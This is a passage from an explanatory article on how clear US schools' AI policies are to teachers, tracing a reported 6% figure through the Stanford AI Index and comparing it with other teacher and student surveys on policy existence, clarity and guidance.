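# How Clear Are Schools' AI Policies to Teachers? The 6% Figure and the Evidence Around It

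## What the 6% figure is about

A school's AI policy is the set of rules that the school or its district adopts on how students and staff may use artificial intelligence. These policies usually focus on generative AI, meaning chatbots and other programs that produce text, images or other content on request. *Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear* (Constantin, 2026), published on the technology news site The Next Web on 14 September 2026, reported that only half of US middle and high schools have any AI policy, and that 6% of the teachers in schools with one describe it as clear. It also reported that 47% of students had wanted to use AI for a task but were unsure whether they were allowed to.

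Constantin took the 6% from the education chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence published in April. The Index is an annual compilation of data, mostly from other organizations. The education chapter draws on College Board student surveys, Code.org course data and federal statistics on degrees. Its editors took the 6% from an earlier survey of teachers and reported it in wording that does not quite match the headline. Anyone who read the figure in September 2026 was therefore seeing older answers at second or third hand. The editors also warn that much of the chapter's data is "limited in scope, lagging in time, or both".

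### Who makes the rules

US K–12 schooling (kindergarten through high school, roughly ages 5 to 18) may have several AI policy documents, and whether a teacher finds the policy clear depends partly on which one they have in mind.

The federal government has the least direct say. The U.S. Department of Education's *Federal Role in Education* calls schooling "primarily a State and local responsibility" and puts the federal share of school funding at about 8%, based on figures more than a decade old. When Congress created the Department, it denied the agency any "direction, supervision, or control" over a school's curriculum, teaching or personnel, except where the law specifically allows it. The Department therefore lists curricula and state education standards among the things it does not determine.

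Federal officials can still attach conditions to funding, enforce privacy and civil-rights statutes, and give advice. In July 2025 the U.S. Department of Education told grant recipients they could spend existing federal grants on AI, within the terms of those programs, and set out principles for using it responsibly. Such guidance need not bind anyone, and officials can withdraw it quickly. In December 2026 the Department rescinded 118 guidance documents at once, saying it wanted to curb "federal micromanagement" (Modan, 2026, *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents*). One was a Biden-era document on AI bias (Klein, 2026, *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools*). The withdrawal did not in itself change any district's AI policy or repeal any of the civil-rights laws that some of the documents interpreted.

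States have more power because their legislatures can pass laws that bind every public school, but they use it unevenly. The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 3301.24* required each school district to adopt an AI policy by 1 July 2026. Legislators left the content open. They told the state education department to write a model policy, but districts don't have to adopt it. Most states have only issued advice, and Stanford HAI describes state guidance as largely nonbinding.

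The school district, the local public body that runs a group of schools, usually sets the rules that bind a teacher. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 3313.20*, for instance, a district's board of education makes the rules necessary for "the government of its employees" and of its pupils. Because teachers work for the district, a board policy is an instruction from their employer, and ignoring it can have consequences that ignoring a federal letter normally does not. Contracts with teacher unions can restrict the policies a board passes, according to Ballotpedia's *School board authority in Ohio*. In *What the Department of Education Doesn’t Do*, published by the U.S. Department of Education, Jim Blew, a former assistant secretary who argues for closing the department, counts 14,000 districts and writes that they and the states "make the everyday rules" for school staff.

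Below the district, a principal can usually add rules for one school, and teachers set rules for the students in their own classes. The district may also expect teachers to set these rules. The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *AI in Education* (2025), the model policy that the Ohio law called for, asks educators to spell out acceptable AI use in course outlines and assignment instructions. A teacher in a district that adopts it is both subject to the policy and responsible for writing part of it.

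All this makes the phrase "your school's AI policy" ambiguous in a questionnaire. One teacher may think of the board's document, another of an email from the principal. Survey researchers also categorize guidance differently. The polling company Gallup, which surveyed 2,069 public school teachers in February and March 2026, classed written policies and official guidance together as "formal" guidance, and verbal conversations and shared norms as "informal". Under this scheme, a teacher bound by a board policy and a teacher given an official leaflet of suggestions fall into the same group.

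### Four things that surveys mix

Suppose a teacher tells a pollster that the school has no clear AI policy. There are at least four facts the answer could reflect.

- A policy exists. Someone in the district office could settle this by producing the document.
- The teacher knows of it.
- The teacher understands it, in roughly the sense its writers intended.
- It covers the case at hand.

A district can have an AI policy that its teachers don't know about. EdSurge's *AI Is in Schools. Teachers Are Not Ready* (2026) reports that three-quarters of districts have AI guidelines, yet 82% of teachers say they have never received formal guidance on using AI in their work. Both figures can be true because the first counts districts and the second counts teachers, and a district can post guidelines on its website for a year without most teachers seeing them.

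People can misunderstand a policy even when they have its text. Kim, Toyama and colleagues (2026), in *It's OK Because*, interviewed 20 undergraduates at 12 US universities about AI in their writing and read the course rules where students supplied them. They distinguish what the instructor intended, what the written policy contains, how the student interprets it, what the student personally thinks acceptable, and what the student then does. These often differed. One student believed that copying and pasting AI-generated text was fine because the syllabus allowed AI for generating ideas. The study covers only a small number of college students, but a schoolteacher reading a board's policy is in a similar position to a student reading a syllabus, because both have to infer the intention behind the text.

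A policy's coverage is also separate from its clarity. A policy could explain clearly which AI products the district may buy and what data those companies may hold, without covering homework at all. A teacher who needs guidance on homework might well call it unclear.

The word "clear" in a survey question therefore combines the third and fourth of these facts, and sometimes the second. The right response to a low score depends on which of them is behind it. Better drafting will not help teachers who have never seen the policy, and circulating it more widely will not help if it omits the cases they deal with.

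### One essay under a vague rule

Editing an essay with AI is a good test case because students do it so often. Stanford HAI's chart of the College Board's 2025 surveys shows how high school students use generative AI for schoolwork. Editing or revising essays was at 50%, the same as brainstorming and one point below finding sources.

Suppose a district's whole rule on student use is "AI may be used responsibly". A student drafts an essay on a novel, pastes it into a chatbot, asks it to improve the writing, and hands in the result. The teacher knows the rule exists and understands its wording, but still cannot tell whether the student broke it.

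The chatbot may have corrected some commas, rewritten every second sentence, or rearranged the argument and supplied a conclusion that the student had not thought of. The word "responsibly" does not distinguish between these cases, so the teacher has to decide which are acceptable, working from a finished essay that may show little trace of what the chatbot did.

The purpose of the assignment matters too. Using a chatbot to smooth sentences may be harmless if the grade is for the student's reading of the novel, but if the class has just spent three weeks on sentence structure, the chatbot has done the work the teacher meant to grade.

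The teacher must also decide whether the student should have disclosed the help, and in how much detail. Disclosure was the policy rule that teachers raised most often in *Wording Matters* (2026), a study of university teachers and students; 13 of the 20 teachers mentioned it. Another decision is whether it was acceptable to put a student's work into this particular chatbot. If the student did go too far, someone has to choose between asking for a rewrite and opening a case under the school's academic integrity rules, which define what counts as a student's own work and what counts as cheating. Two teachers at the same school could reach opposite conclusions on each of these points without either misreading the rule.

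A more detailed policy leaves teachers with less to guess. Under Ohio's model policy, AI may support student work, such as by helping with brainstorming or feedback, but AI-generated work "must not replace student work". Students must cite AI assistance, and nobody may use a tool the district has not approved. If the chatbot in the example was not on the approved list, the teacher would know that using it broke the policy.

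Even if the chatbot was approved, the model policy does not classify rewriting a student's sentences on request, which is more than feedback but less than writing the essay. Corrections can be unclear too. The Ohio department does not count grammar, spelling and punctuation suggestions as generative AI, but it describes them as features commonly found in word processors, so it is debatable whether identical corrections from a chatbot are also exempt.

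The Ohio department's solution is to have educators set expectations for each assignment. That seems reasonable, since the right expectations for the novel essay differ from those for the sentence-structure exercise. It also means that a teacher can work under a fairly detailed policy and still accurately report that it doesn't settle the cases they face.

### Reading the percentages

The meaning of the 6% figure depends on its base, the group of which it is a percentage. The calculations here use the finding that half of schools have a policy and assume, for simplicity, that half of teachers work in those schools. If the 6% refers to teachers in schools with a policy, as The Next Web reported, then about 3% of all teachers have a policy they call clear. If it refers to all teachers, then 6% of all teachers do, which is about 12% of those in schools with a policy.

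A better-documented survey shows the same effect with real data. *AI Security Literacy* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes answers from up to 1,987 public school teachers, whom the research organization RAND surveyed with Gallup in fall 2025. Of these teachers, 34.5% reported that their school had an AI policy, and 36.2% of that group called it very or extremely clear. Multiplying the two gives 12.5% of all teachers. A headline could accurately use either "36%" or "12%", provided it states whether the base is teachers who reported a policy or all teachers.

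"Don't know" answers have a similar effect. In the same data, 25.8% of teachers did not know whether their school had a policy. The share reporting a policy is 34.5% if those teachers are counted in the base and 46.5% (34.5 divided by 74.2) if they are not. Excluding them also hides a group of teachers who are not being guided by a policy, since they don't know whether one exists.

The 6% figure combines the strongest answers on a graded scale, "very clear" and "extremely clear". Including a milder answer, such as "somewhat clear", would have raised the share or left it unchanged. A yes-or-no question would instead have forced people with middling opinions to choose a side.

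The result also depends on which teachers answered. In a nationally representative survey of teachers, researchers draw or weight the sample to match the national teacher population. Gallup recruited its teachers from a probability-based panel, in which people have a known chance of selection. A volunteer sample consists of whoever chose to respond, perhaps to a link in a newsletter. Teachers who are enthusiastic or angry about AI may be more likely to respond, and collecting more volunteers would not correct that bias.

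Even a well-drawn sample will differ a little from the population by chance. Pollsters express this as a margin of sampling error, usually at 95% confidence, meaning that about 95 samples in 100 would give a range containing the true value. For a simple random sample the formula is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the share giving the answer and n is the number of people who answered the question. If 6% of 1,000 teachers call their policy clear, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points, so the true figure is probably between 4.5% and 7.5%. With only 200 teachers, the margin grows to 3.3 points.

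Pollsters normally quote the margin of sampling error for answers near 50%, where it is widest. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), an explainer from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), gives a margin of 3 points for a sample of 1,000 and 6.9 points for a subgroup of 200 within it. Morning Consult's *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (2026), an online survey for IBM, likewise lists 3 points for its 1,019 educators and 6 points for the 261 who work in high schools. AAPOR adds that the calculation does not apply to opt-in samples and that no formula measures the error from a badly worded question.

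Sampling error, even of six points, cannot explain the gap between 6% and the 36.2% that Yocam and colleagues found. The two surveys must also have differed in when they took place, whom they reached, what they asked, or how the researchers grouped the answers.

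## Tracing the 6% figure to its source

Comparing the two questionnaires could explain that gap, but Stanford HAI identifies the survey behind the 6% only as "a teacher survey" and gives no name, date or sample size. The editors cite research from five organizations on the same page. Three of them do not appear to be the source of the figure, but the other two might be.

The accompanying claim that half of schools have an AI policy is much easier to trace. It comes from a March 2025 Gallup survey of young people, and it also changed as people repeated it.

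### Three wordings

Stanford HAI's editors reported the number in two ways. In the body of the education chapter, on page 314, they report teachers saying that "only 6% of their schools had clear, comprehensive policies". In the chapter highlights, they write that "just 6% of teachers say those policies are clear". Constantin used the highlights' version in the headline for The Next Web, then specified in the article that the 6% refers to teachers in schools with a policy.

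The second and third versions omit the word "comprehensive", which matters because a clear policy can leave a lot out. A teacher whose district's only AI rule is a ban on chatbots for graded work could truthfully say the district has no clear, comprehensive policy. Someone reading the headline would then count that teacher among those who don't find the policy clear.

If the survey asked about both qualities at once, 6% is the minimum share of teachers who think their school's policy is clear, since some of the others may think it is clear but not comprehensive. It is also possible that the teachers never saw the word "comprehensive" and that the editors added it as a summary.

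The base of the percentage changed as well. Taken literally, the sentence on page 314 is about the share of schools, which a survey of teachers measures poorly because large schools employ more of the teachers. For example, if nine schools have 20 teachers each, a tenth has 120, and only the tenth has a clear policy, then 10% of the schools have one but 40% of the teachers work under one. The editors probably meant that 6% of the teachers said their school had a clear policy. The base would then be all the teachers in the survey, including those whose school had no policy.

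The highlights suggest that the 6% figure covers a narrower group of teachers. The sentence first states that half of middle and high schools have AI policies, so "those policies" seems to refer to the policies at those schools, and the teachers rating them would have to work there. Constantin stated this explicitly. It is a fair reading of the highlights, but nothing in the body text supports it.

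### Looking for the teacher survey

The links on page 314 lead to work by RAND, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, a nonprofit), Gallup, Project Tomorrow and the College Board. Judging by their order, they belong to a paragraph about students' use of AI and to its footnote. The 6% figure appears in a later paragraph on school policies, which seems to have no links. That paragraph also gives several Gallup results without links, so the lack of a citation for the 6% figure does not mean that the teacher survey came from somewhere else.

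Gallup's 2025 survey cannot be the source, because it included no teachers. In Gallup's report on the survey, *How American Youth View and Use Artificial Intelligence*, 6% of the students whose school had AI rules called them "not clear at all". That is almost the opposite of the Index's claim, and there is no evidence that the two numbers are connected.

The College Board, which runs the SAT and the Advanced Placement (AP) courses, did survey about 1,600 AP teachers in December 2024. *U.S. High School Students' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Adair, Howell and colleagues, 2025) reports their answers on how AI affects learning, whether the school network blocked AI tools, and how they approached student use. The closest result to the 6% figure is that about 10% of AP teachers at high schools that let students use AI said they encouraged appropriate use and "have implemented specific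 guidelines". That answer describes the teacher's own practice and is not a rating of the school's policy.

Adair, Congiusta and colleagues (2025) broke down the same teachers' answers by type of school in *Variation in High School Student, Parent, and Teacher Attitudes*. Public high school teachers were 23 percentage points more likely than private school teachers to say their school had no policy on student use of AI. This result doesn't measure clarity, because a teacher who reports a policy may still find it unclear.

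Project Tomorrow, an education nonprofit, ran a much larger survey covering the 2024–25 school year. It reached more than 65,000 people across 670 schools, according to K-12 Dive, including 7,127 teachers, according to The 74. In Project Tomorrow's *Students Have Outpaced Adults in AI Adoption*, 69% of teachers said that identifying clear AI guidelines should be a top priority for school and district leaders. In its *AI in K–12 Education* (2026), 59% thought most district leaders did not know enough about AI to make good decisions. Neither figure measures how teachers rated the policy they had, though teachers with unclear policies might well give both answers. The 6% figure does not appear in these summaries or in the release Project Tomorrow (2025) issued with its national report.

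That leaves RAND and CDT as possible sources, since a question about how clear the policy was would fit easily into either survey. RAND's report draws on more than 16,000 students, parents, teachers, principals and district leaders in eight nationally representative groups, according to Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025). CDT asked teachers about both rules and support. MeriTalk reports that 46% of them said their school generally permitted AI in 2024–25, up from 36% the year before. Fewer than half had received any AI training or information from their school, according to Government Technology.

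The full AI Index also has an appendix listing the works cited in individual chapters. The science chapter's list is alphabetical and does not link entries to particular sentences. A similar list for the education chapter could narrow down the possible sources of the 6% figure, but it would not show which one the figure came from.

The source may also be one of the many surveys that the editors did not link to. aiEDU's *K-12 AI Research Atlas* (2026), a catalogue by an education nonprofit, lists 360 studies of AI in schools published between January 2023 and August 2026, and 139 of them covered teachers. Only 81 of the 360 are probability surveys, while 186 are surveys of other kinds, such as opt-in panels. Readers can therefore tell very little about the quality of the evidence from the phrase "a teacher survey."

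Without the original, several basic facts about the 6% are unknown:

- what the question asked, and whether it included the word "comprehensive"
- which answers the teachers could choose from
- how many teachers took part, how the researchers recruited them, and whether all of them taught in US K–12 schools
- when they answered.

Some of these gaps affect how far anyone can rely on the 6% figure. Readers can't calculate a margin of error or tell how many of the other 94% had an unclear policy, how many had none, and how many didn't know. Teachers in Yocam and colleagues' survey answered on a graded scale, but those behind the 6% figure may not have.

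Other surveys suggest that many teachers lack clear rules, though they do not confirm the 6% figure. In Educators for Excellence's *AI Voices from the Classroom* (2025), fewer than a quarter of teachers called their school's policy very clear. Langreo (2025) reported in *Schools’ AI Policies Are Still Not Clear to Teachers and Students* that 60% of educators disagreed that their district had made its AI policies clear to them.

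### Half of schools, according to their students

Gallup surveyed 3,465 people aged 13 to 28 online from 6 to 13 March 2025, in a joint project with the Walton Family Foundation and GSV Ventures. Of these, 1,460 were still in K–12 school, and Gallup reached them through adults on its probability-based panel who had children at home. The margin of sampling error for the students is 3.3 points, compared with about 2.6 for a simple random sample of the same size, because Gallup's figure also allows for the effect of weighting.

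The survey asked students, "Does your school have rules about using artificial intelligence for schoolwork?" Those who said yes then answered a second question about whether the rules let them use it. The results, as shares of all K–12 students in the survey, were:

- 28% said their school allowed AI in at least some circumstances.
- 22% said it did not allow AI.
- 49% said their school had no AI policy, or were unsure whether it had one.

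The very few remaining respondents knew of rules but were unsure whether the rules allowed AI. Gallup put the total with rules at 51%, the source of the Index's "about half".

The 51% figure is a share of students, not schools. Two students at the same school could give different answers, and a student might mistake one teacher's classroom rule for a school policy. Gallup's report attributes the figure to students' accounts of their own schools, and says only that about half of middle and high schools "appear to have clearly stated policies". Stanford HAI left out both qualifications and wrote that about half of schools have policies.

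A bigger problem is that Gallup's report does not say how many of the 49% thought their school had no policy and how many didn't know. Gallup's press release for the survey, *Gen Z Is Using AI* (2025), mentions both groups, but the summary at the front of the full report says that 49% of students report no "clear policies". In Constantin's introduction to the story in The Next Web, the figure became "half of their schools have no policy at all".

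The unsure group could be large. In Project Tomorrow's survey, 61% of students in grades 6–12 did not know or were unsure whether there were policies on using AI for schoolwork, K-12 Dive reports. The two surveys used different samples, so this percentage cannot be applied directly to Gallup's 49%. But it suggests that many students who report no policy, or who aren't sure, may attend a school that has one. It is safest to say that about half of students in Gallup's survey knew of AI rules at their school in March 2025. The share of schools with rules could have been higher or lower.

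The same caution applies to the Index's statement that schools with AI policies are more likely to be in wealthier and more urban areas. In Gallup's data, 66% of students in counties with a median household income of at least $95,000 reported rules, against 34% in counties below $55,000. In metropolitan counties, 54% of students reported rules, against 38% in other counties. Some of these gaps could come from how well schools tell students about their rules, which the survey cannot separate from whether the rules exist.

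The editors also misstated what the rules allow. After reporting that about half of schools have policies, they write that "of that, only 28% permit AI use in some circumstances, while 22% do not", which makes the percentages sound like shares of the schools with policies. Half of those schools would then neither permit nor prohibit AI, which makes little sense. Gallup's chart gives 28% and 22% as shares of all students, and together they account for nearly all of the 51% who reported rules.

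Dividing the survey's percentages by 51% gives the shares the editors seem to have intended. Among students who said their school had rules, about 55% said the rules allowed some AI use and about 43% said they did not. The Index therefore makes school policies look more restrictive than students reported. Its wording implies that only about 14% of students (28% of 51%) attend a school whose rules allow some AI use, but the survey found 28%.

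Stanford HAI handled the 47% figure better. Gallup asked students whether they had ever wanted to use AI for schoolwork but were unsure if they could. They could answer yes, no, or that they had never wanted to use it. The Index and Constantin both describe the 47% who said yes in almost the same terms as the question. Gallup went beyond the question in its press release, writing that these students "have avoided using AI in schoolwork" because they weren't sure. Gallup didn't ask what they did next, so some may have gone ahead and others may have asked a teacher.

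The word "ever" also limits what we can conclude from the 47%. A student who hesitated over one assignment two years earlier would answer yes, as would a student who is unsure every week. Constantin's comment that roughly half the student population "is guessing at the rules" describes ongoing uncertainty, which Gallup did not measure.

### What the base does to the comparison

The 6% could be a share of all teachers or only of those whose schools have an AI policy. If half of teachers have a policy, the first reading means that 12% of those teachers call it clear, and the second means that only 3% of all teachers have a clear one.

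However, the figure of one half comes from students' reports. Teachers in Yocam and colleagues' data reported policies less often, at 34.5%, and using that share widens the gap between the results.

| Share of teachers with a policy | If the 6% is of all teachers, share of those with a policy who call it clear | If the 6% is of teachers with a policy, share of all teachers with a clear one |
|---|---|---|
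| 50% | 12% | 3% |
| 34.5% | 17% | 2% |

All these percentages are low, so the policies look unclear whichever base is used, but the base affects how the 6% compares with other results. The Index describes it as "even lower" than the 36% of students who called their school's rules extremely clear, but omits that the 36% covers only students who said their school had rules. Those students were 51% of the total, so about 18% of all students reported extremely clear rules. If the 6% is also a share of everyone surveyed, students were three times as likely as teachers to report a clear policy. If it covers only teachers with a policy, the comparable student figure is 36%, which is six times as high.

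Counting only "extremely clear" answers lowers the student figure too. Of the students with rules, 20% called them "slightly clear" and 6% "not clear at all", which leaves about 38% for the one remaining answer, "somewhat clear". Roughly three-quarters therefore chose one of the top two answers, and reporting that figure instead would have made school policies look better.

If the 6% refers to all teachers, the comparable figure in Yocam and colleagues' survey is 12.5% rather than 36.2%, which also narrows the gap between the two surveys. A stricter question that asked for a "comprehensive" policy might account for much of the remaining difference. Page 314 is more plausibly read as referring to all teachers, though only the original questionnaire could confirm this.

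### How old the answers were

Gallup released its student results on 8 April 2025, about a month after the survey. Stanford HAI reused them in April 2026, and The Next Web published its story on 14 September 2026. By then the students' answers were 18 months old, although the story reports them in the present tense.

The teachers' answers are harder to date. They must have been at least five months old when the story appeared, since the Index came out in April. If they came from RAND or CDT, they were about the 2024–25 school year, which had ended more than a year before the story.

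That is a long time when schools' AI rules are changing quickly. CDT's figure for the share of teachers whose school generally permitted AI rose by ten percentage points in one year. Ohio required every district to adopt an AI policy by 1 July 2026, which was after the Index was published but before the story in The Next Web. An Ohio teacher who had no policy to rate in spring 2025 should have had one by the time the story appeared.

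## What teachers say in other surveys

Between December 2024 and May 2026, several pollsters asked US teachers about AI rules and published enough detail to judge the answers. The results range from 5% of teachers reporting formal district guidelines to 74% reporting a school policy of some kind, mostly because the questions differed. Together, the surveys suggest that 6% is far too low as a share of teachers who have a policy, but believable as a share of all teachers.

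### The closest comparison

The best check on the 6% is a survey that RAND ran with Gallup in fall 2025, because it covered both whether a school had an AI policy and how clear it was. RAND drew the sample from its American Teacher Panel, a standing group of public school teachers recruited by probability sampling. Gallup has used the panel repeatedly, and Harvard researchers also used it for RAND's *Educator AI Policies and Challenges Survey, Spring 2025* (2025).

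This is the survey that Yocam and colleagues analyzed, using up to 1,987 responses. Their results divide all teachers into four groups:

- 12.5% had a policy and called it very or extremely clear (36.2% of the 34.5% who reported one).
- 22.0% had a policy and rated it lower.
- 25.8% did not know whether their school had one.
- 39.7% make up the remainder, presumably teachers who said their school had none.

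If the 6% refers to all teachers, it is about half of that 12.5%, and if it refers only to teachers with a policy, it is a sixth of the 36.2%.

The choice of cut-off could explain much of either gap. Yocam and colleagues do not separate "extremely clear" from "very clear", but Gallup did for a different question when it surveyed the panel again in early 2026. In Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2026), 10% of teachers said the expectations for adapting curriculum materials were extremely clear, and another 28% said very clear. If ratings of AI policies split in the same proportions, about 10% of teachers with a policy would have called it extremely clear, or 3% of all teachers. A pollster who counted only the top answer could therefore get a single-digit result even if teachers held much the same opinions.

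The curriculum ratings also help in judging whether 36.2% is low. Teachers have been adapting curricula for much longer than they have been dealing with chatbots, yet only 38% found the expectations for it very or extremely clear. Gallup found that 45% said the same about what counts as excellent teaching at their school. Teachers who have an AI policy seem to find it about as clear as other things their schools expect of them. AI differs more in how many teachers have no policy, or don't know of one.

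As a rough estimate, about 36% of teachers would have a clear policy if every teacher had one and rated its clarity as teachers with policies do now. If instead every existing policy became clear and no school adopted a new one, the figure would be 34.5%. Either change alone would leave about two-thirds of teachers without a clear policy.

The policy figures are incidental to the paper by Yocam and colleagues, who propose a framework for teaching AI security. They also sell schools a learning platform built on it, so they have some stake in showing that schools lack guidance. But the survey data belong to RAND, and anyone who registers can get them, so other researchers can check the percentages.

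### Earlier ratings of clarity

An advocacy group founded by teachers had asked about clarity more directly the winter before. For Educators for Excellence's *Voices from the Classroom 2025* (2025), the research firm Penta Group Intelligence surveyed 1,000 full-time public school teachers online from 18 December 2024 to 3 February 2025. One question was "How clear is your school's policy on the use of AI?" Educators for Excellence published these answers, as shares of all the teachers:

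- Very clear: 23%
- Somewhat clear: 25%
- Not too clear: 15%
- Not clear at all: 11%
- My school does not have an AI policy: 26%

The group added the top two answers together and reported that "only" 48% of teachers called the policy clear. Among teachers with a policy, the figure is 65%. Counting only "very clear" gives 23% of all teachers, or 31% of those with a policy.

The 31% is fairly close to the 36.2% in the fall 2025 data, so teachers in the two surveys rated the clarity of the policies they have roughly alike. The scales differed, though, because "very clear" was the top answer in one survey and the other had "extremely clear" above it. The share of teachers who have a policy differed sharply, at 74% in the Educators for Excellence survey and 34.5% in the RAND–Gallup survey.

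Answers also varied between groups of teachers. In charter schools, which are publicly funded but run outside the usual district system, 36% called the policy very clear, compared with 21% in traditional public schools. Suburban teachers gave the least favorable answers, with 15% calling the policy very clear and 33% saying there was none. Among urban teachers, the figures were 28% and 18%. This is hard to reconcile with Gallup's student survey, in which AI rules were more common in richer and more metropolitan counties. Each subgroup contains far fewer than 1,000 teachers, so these percentages are less reliable than the national ones.

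An EdWeek Research Center survey from almost the same time, December 2024, found that 60% of educators did not think their district had made its AI policies clear to them. Langreo reports that 60% also said the policies were not clear to students. The result is now mostly of historical interest. The sample also included principals and district administrators, some of whom write or announce the policies, so the share might have been higher among teachers alone.

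An unclear policy does not always cause problems for teachers. A middle school principal in California told Langreo that the lack of a clear policy had caused no confusion at her school, because only a couple of teachers used AI often and the rest had other priorities. Teachers at a school like hers could truthfully call the policy unclear in a survey without much wanting it clarified.

### Whether the school has a policy at all

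The gap between 74% and 34.5% is the largest among the surveys, and timing doesn't explain it. Schools were adopting AI policies during 2025, so the later survey should have found the higher figure, but it found the lower one.

The wording probably explains much of the gap. Educators for Excellence asked how clear the policy was, which assumes there is one, and offered no "don't know" answer. A teacher who had heard nothing about AI rules could choose "my school does not have an AI policy", but might just as naturally choose "not clear at all". In the fall 2025 survey, a quarter of teachers said they did not know. Even if all of them were counted as having a policy, the total would be only 60%, so something else must explain at least 14 points of the gap. The samples may also differ. Educators for Excellence describes its sample as nationally representative, but its methodology statement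 does not explain how Penta recruited the teachers.

Many teachers who are unsure whether their school has a policy seem to answer "no" when a survey offers only yes or no. Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) asked 545 teachers from 27 April to 5 May 2026 whether their school had "a formal policy on student use of AI". There was no "don't know" option, and 33% said yes while 65% said no. In the RAND–Gallup data, the teachers without a policy and those who didn't know add up to 65.5%, which is close to Ipsos' 65%, though the match may be partly luck.

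Ipsos used its own probability-based panel, so its 33% is independent evidence that about a third of teachers know of a policy. The estimate is less precise, with a margin of error of 5 points. The sample also differs slightly from RAND's, because Ipsos did not limit it to public school teachers and 7% of respondents said they worked in preschools.

Ipsos asked separately about a formal policy on teachers' own use of AI, and 23% reported one. Ipsos did not publish the overlap between the two answers, so the share of teachers whose school had at least one policy could be anywhere from 33%, if every school with rules for teachers also had rules for students, to 56%, if no school had both. Teachers who are asked about "an AI policy" have to decide for themselves whether rules covering only one group count.

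Ipsos also asked teachers to describe their school's overall approach to AI. Of those surveyed, 39% said their school was encouraging them to use it in the classroom, and 7% said it was discouraging them. Another 52% chose a single answer that covered both schools that had offered no guidance and teachers who weren't sure what the guidance was. Many teachers therefore lack direction, but the result doesn't show whether their schools need to write guidance or explain what they have already written.

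AI policies seem to have become more common. Another Gallup survey of the RAND panel covered 2,232 teachers from 18 March to 11 April 2025, and 19% were at schools with an AI policy, according to KTVZ, an Oregon television station. If Gallup asked the question the same way that fall, the share rose to 34.5% in about half a year. The Ipsos result from spring 2026 is no higher, but Ipsos asked about a "formal" policy, which is a narrower term, so the result doesn't show that schools had stopped adopting policies.

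Answers about policies can reflect opinions as well as facts. Education Week (2025) reported that almost 40% of educators said their district or school had set "meaningful guardrails" on AI, while 45% said they had no AI policy. More Trump voters than Harris voters reported guardrails. Their schools may have differed, but two colleagues at the same school could also disagree about whether its rules are good enough to count as "meaningful".

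### Formal guidance is rarer

Teachers report less official help with their own use of AI. Gallup's 2026 teacher survey, which ran from 9 February to 2 March, listed ten work tasks, including preparing to teach, making worksheets, grading and one-to-one tutoring. For each task that applied to them, teachers said whether they had received formal guidance, informal guidance or none. The overall results were:

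- 18% had received formal guidance on at least one task.
- 48% had received only informal guidance.
- 34% had received no guidance on any of them.

The margin of sampling error for the full sample is 2.5 points. The 18% is a generous count, because it includes teachers who had only an official memo about a single task. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, by Ash and Senseman for Gallup, reported that fewer than one teacher in ten had formal guidance for any given task. The share with no guidance at all was 47% for making assignments and other class materials, 58% for grading and feedback, and 69% for one-to-one instruction or tutoring.

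In the fall, 34.5% of teachers reported a school policy, but only 18% of the same panel reported formal guidance a few months later. Gallup's 2026 question was about teachers' own work. A district policy on when students may use chatbots for homework would count as an AI policy in the fall survey, but it doesn't guide a teacher on using AI to write a worksheet. Gallup also asked what teachers had *received*, and teachers may not think of a policy on the district website as something they received. The Ipsos figure of 23% for a formal policy on teacher use is much closer to the 18%, which suggests that a good part of the difference comes from whose AI use the rules cover.

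More than half of the 82% of teachers without formal guidance had informal guidance, which can also be clear. The 82% therefore doesn't measure how many teachers are confused. If a principal tells a staff meeting never to enter students' names into a chatbot, everyone there can follow that rule, even though it isn't formal unless the school makes it official. Written rules have other advantages, such as being available to a teacher who missed the meeting.

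Guidance of either kind is often neutral about AI use, but this varies by task. In Ash and Senseman's figures, 54% of teachers who got guidance on grading said it neither encouraged nor discouraged AI use, while 36% felt encouraged and 10% felt discouraged. Guidance more often encouraged AI use for preparing to teach, where 53% said it did, and for adapting materials to individual students, where 58% did. Ash and Senseman's statement that most teachers who get guidance on a task say it neither encourages nor discourages AI use is therefore correct for grading but not for the other two tasks. Formal guidance was more encouraging than informal guidance. On making student materials, 69% of teachers with formal guidance said it encouraged them to use AI, compared with 51% of those with informal guidance.

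Langreo (2026), in *Teachers Say Lack of AI Guidance Is a Major Problem*, interviewed Ray Yanek, an English teacher at a high school in Streator, Illinois, that had no formal guidance on AI. He said some teachers were not experimenting with AI because they didn't know what was acceptable. An assistant principal there said school leaders were waiting for the state to act because they didn't want to write a full policy and then have to redo it.

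The result closest to 6% comes from a survey of science and mathematics teachers. *Emerging Patterns of GenAI Use in K-12 Science and Mathematics Education* (Esbenshade, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports RAND's survey of 979 public school teachers on its panel, conducted from 30 April 2025 into May. Asked about their district's approach to generative AI, 5% said it had formal guidelines, 42% said its policies were informal or still in development, and 48% said it had none. The margin of sampling error is at most 3.2 points. Almost half the sample (464 teachers) taught both subjects in elementary schools, and RAND weighted the answers to match the national teaching force.

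In the same survey, 45% of teachers named unclear district guidelines as an obstacle to using generative AI in their work. About 95% had no formal guidelines, so at least half of all the teachers had none and did not name unclear guidelines as an obstacle. More teachers cited the time needed to learn the tools (61%) and a lack of training (54%). Only 9% said their district's policies were too restrictive.

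Esbenshade and colleagues also describe their 5% in several ways. In the summary, it is the share of teachers whose district has "formal guidelines in place". A later passage refers to teachers in schools with formal policies, and another to the 5% who reported "well-formed and clear" guidelines at their schools. The answer teachers chose was about whether the guidelines were formal, and a formal document can be hard to understand. There is no evidence that the AI Index took its 6% from this survey, but the example shows that even researchers describing their own data can easily present a result about formal policies as one about clear policies.

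### The results side by side

The table lists the US surveys in date order, with the AI Index figure at the top. Questions not in quotation marks are paraphrases.

| Survey | Date | Base | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index | Unknown; before April 2026 | All teachers, or those with a policy | Unknown | 6% "clear" or "clear, comprehensive" |
| EdWeek Research Center, reported by Langreo | December 2024 | 990 teachers, principals and district administrators | Agree or disagree that the district has made its AI policies clear to you | 60% disagreed |
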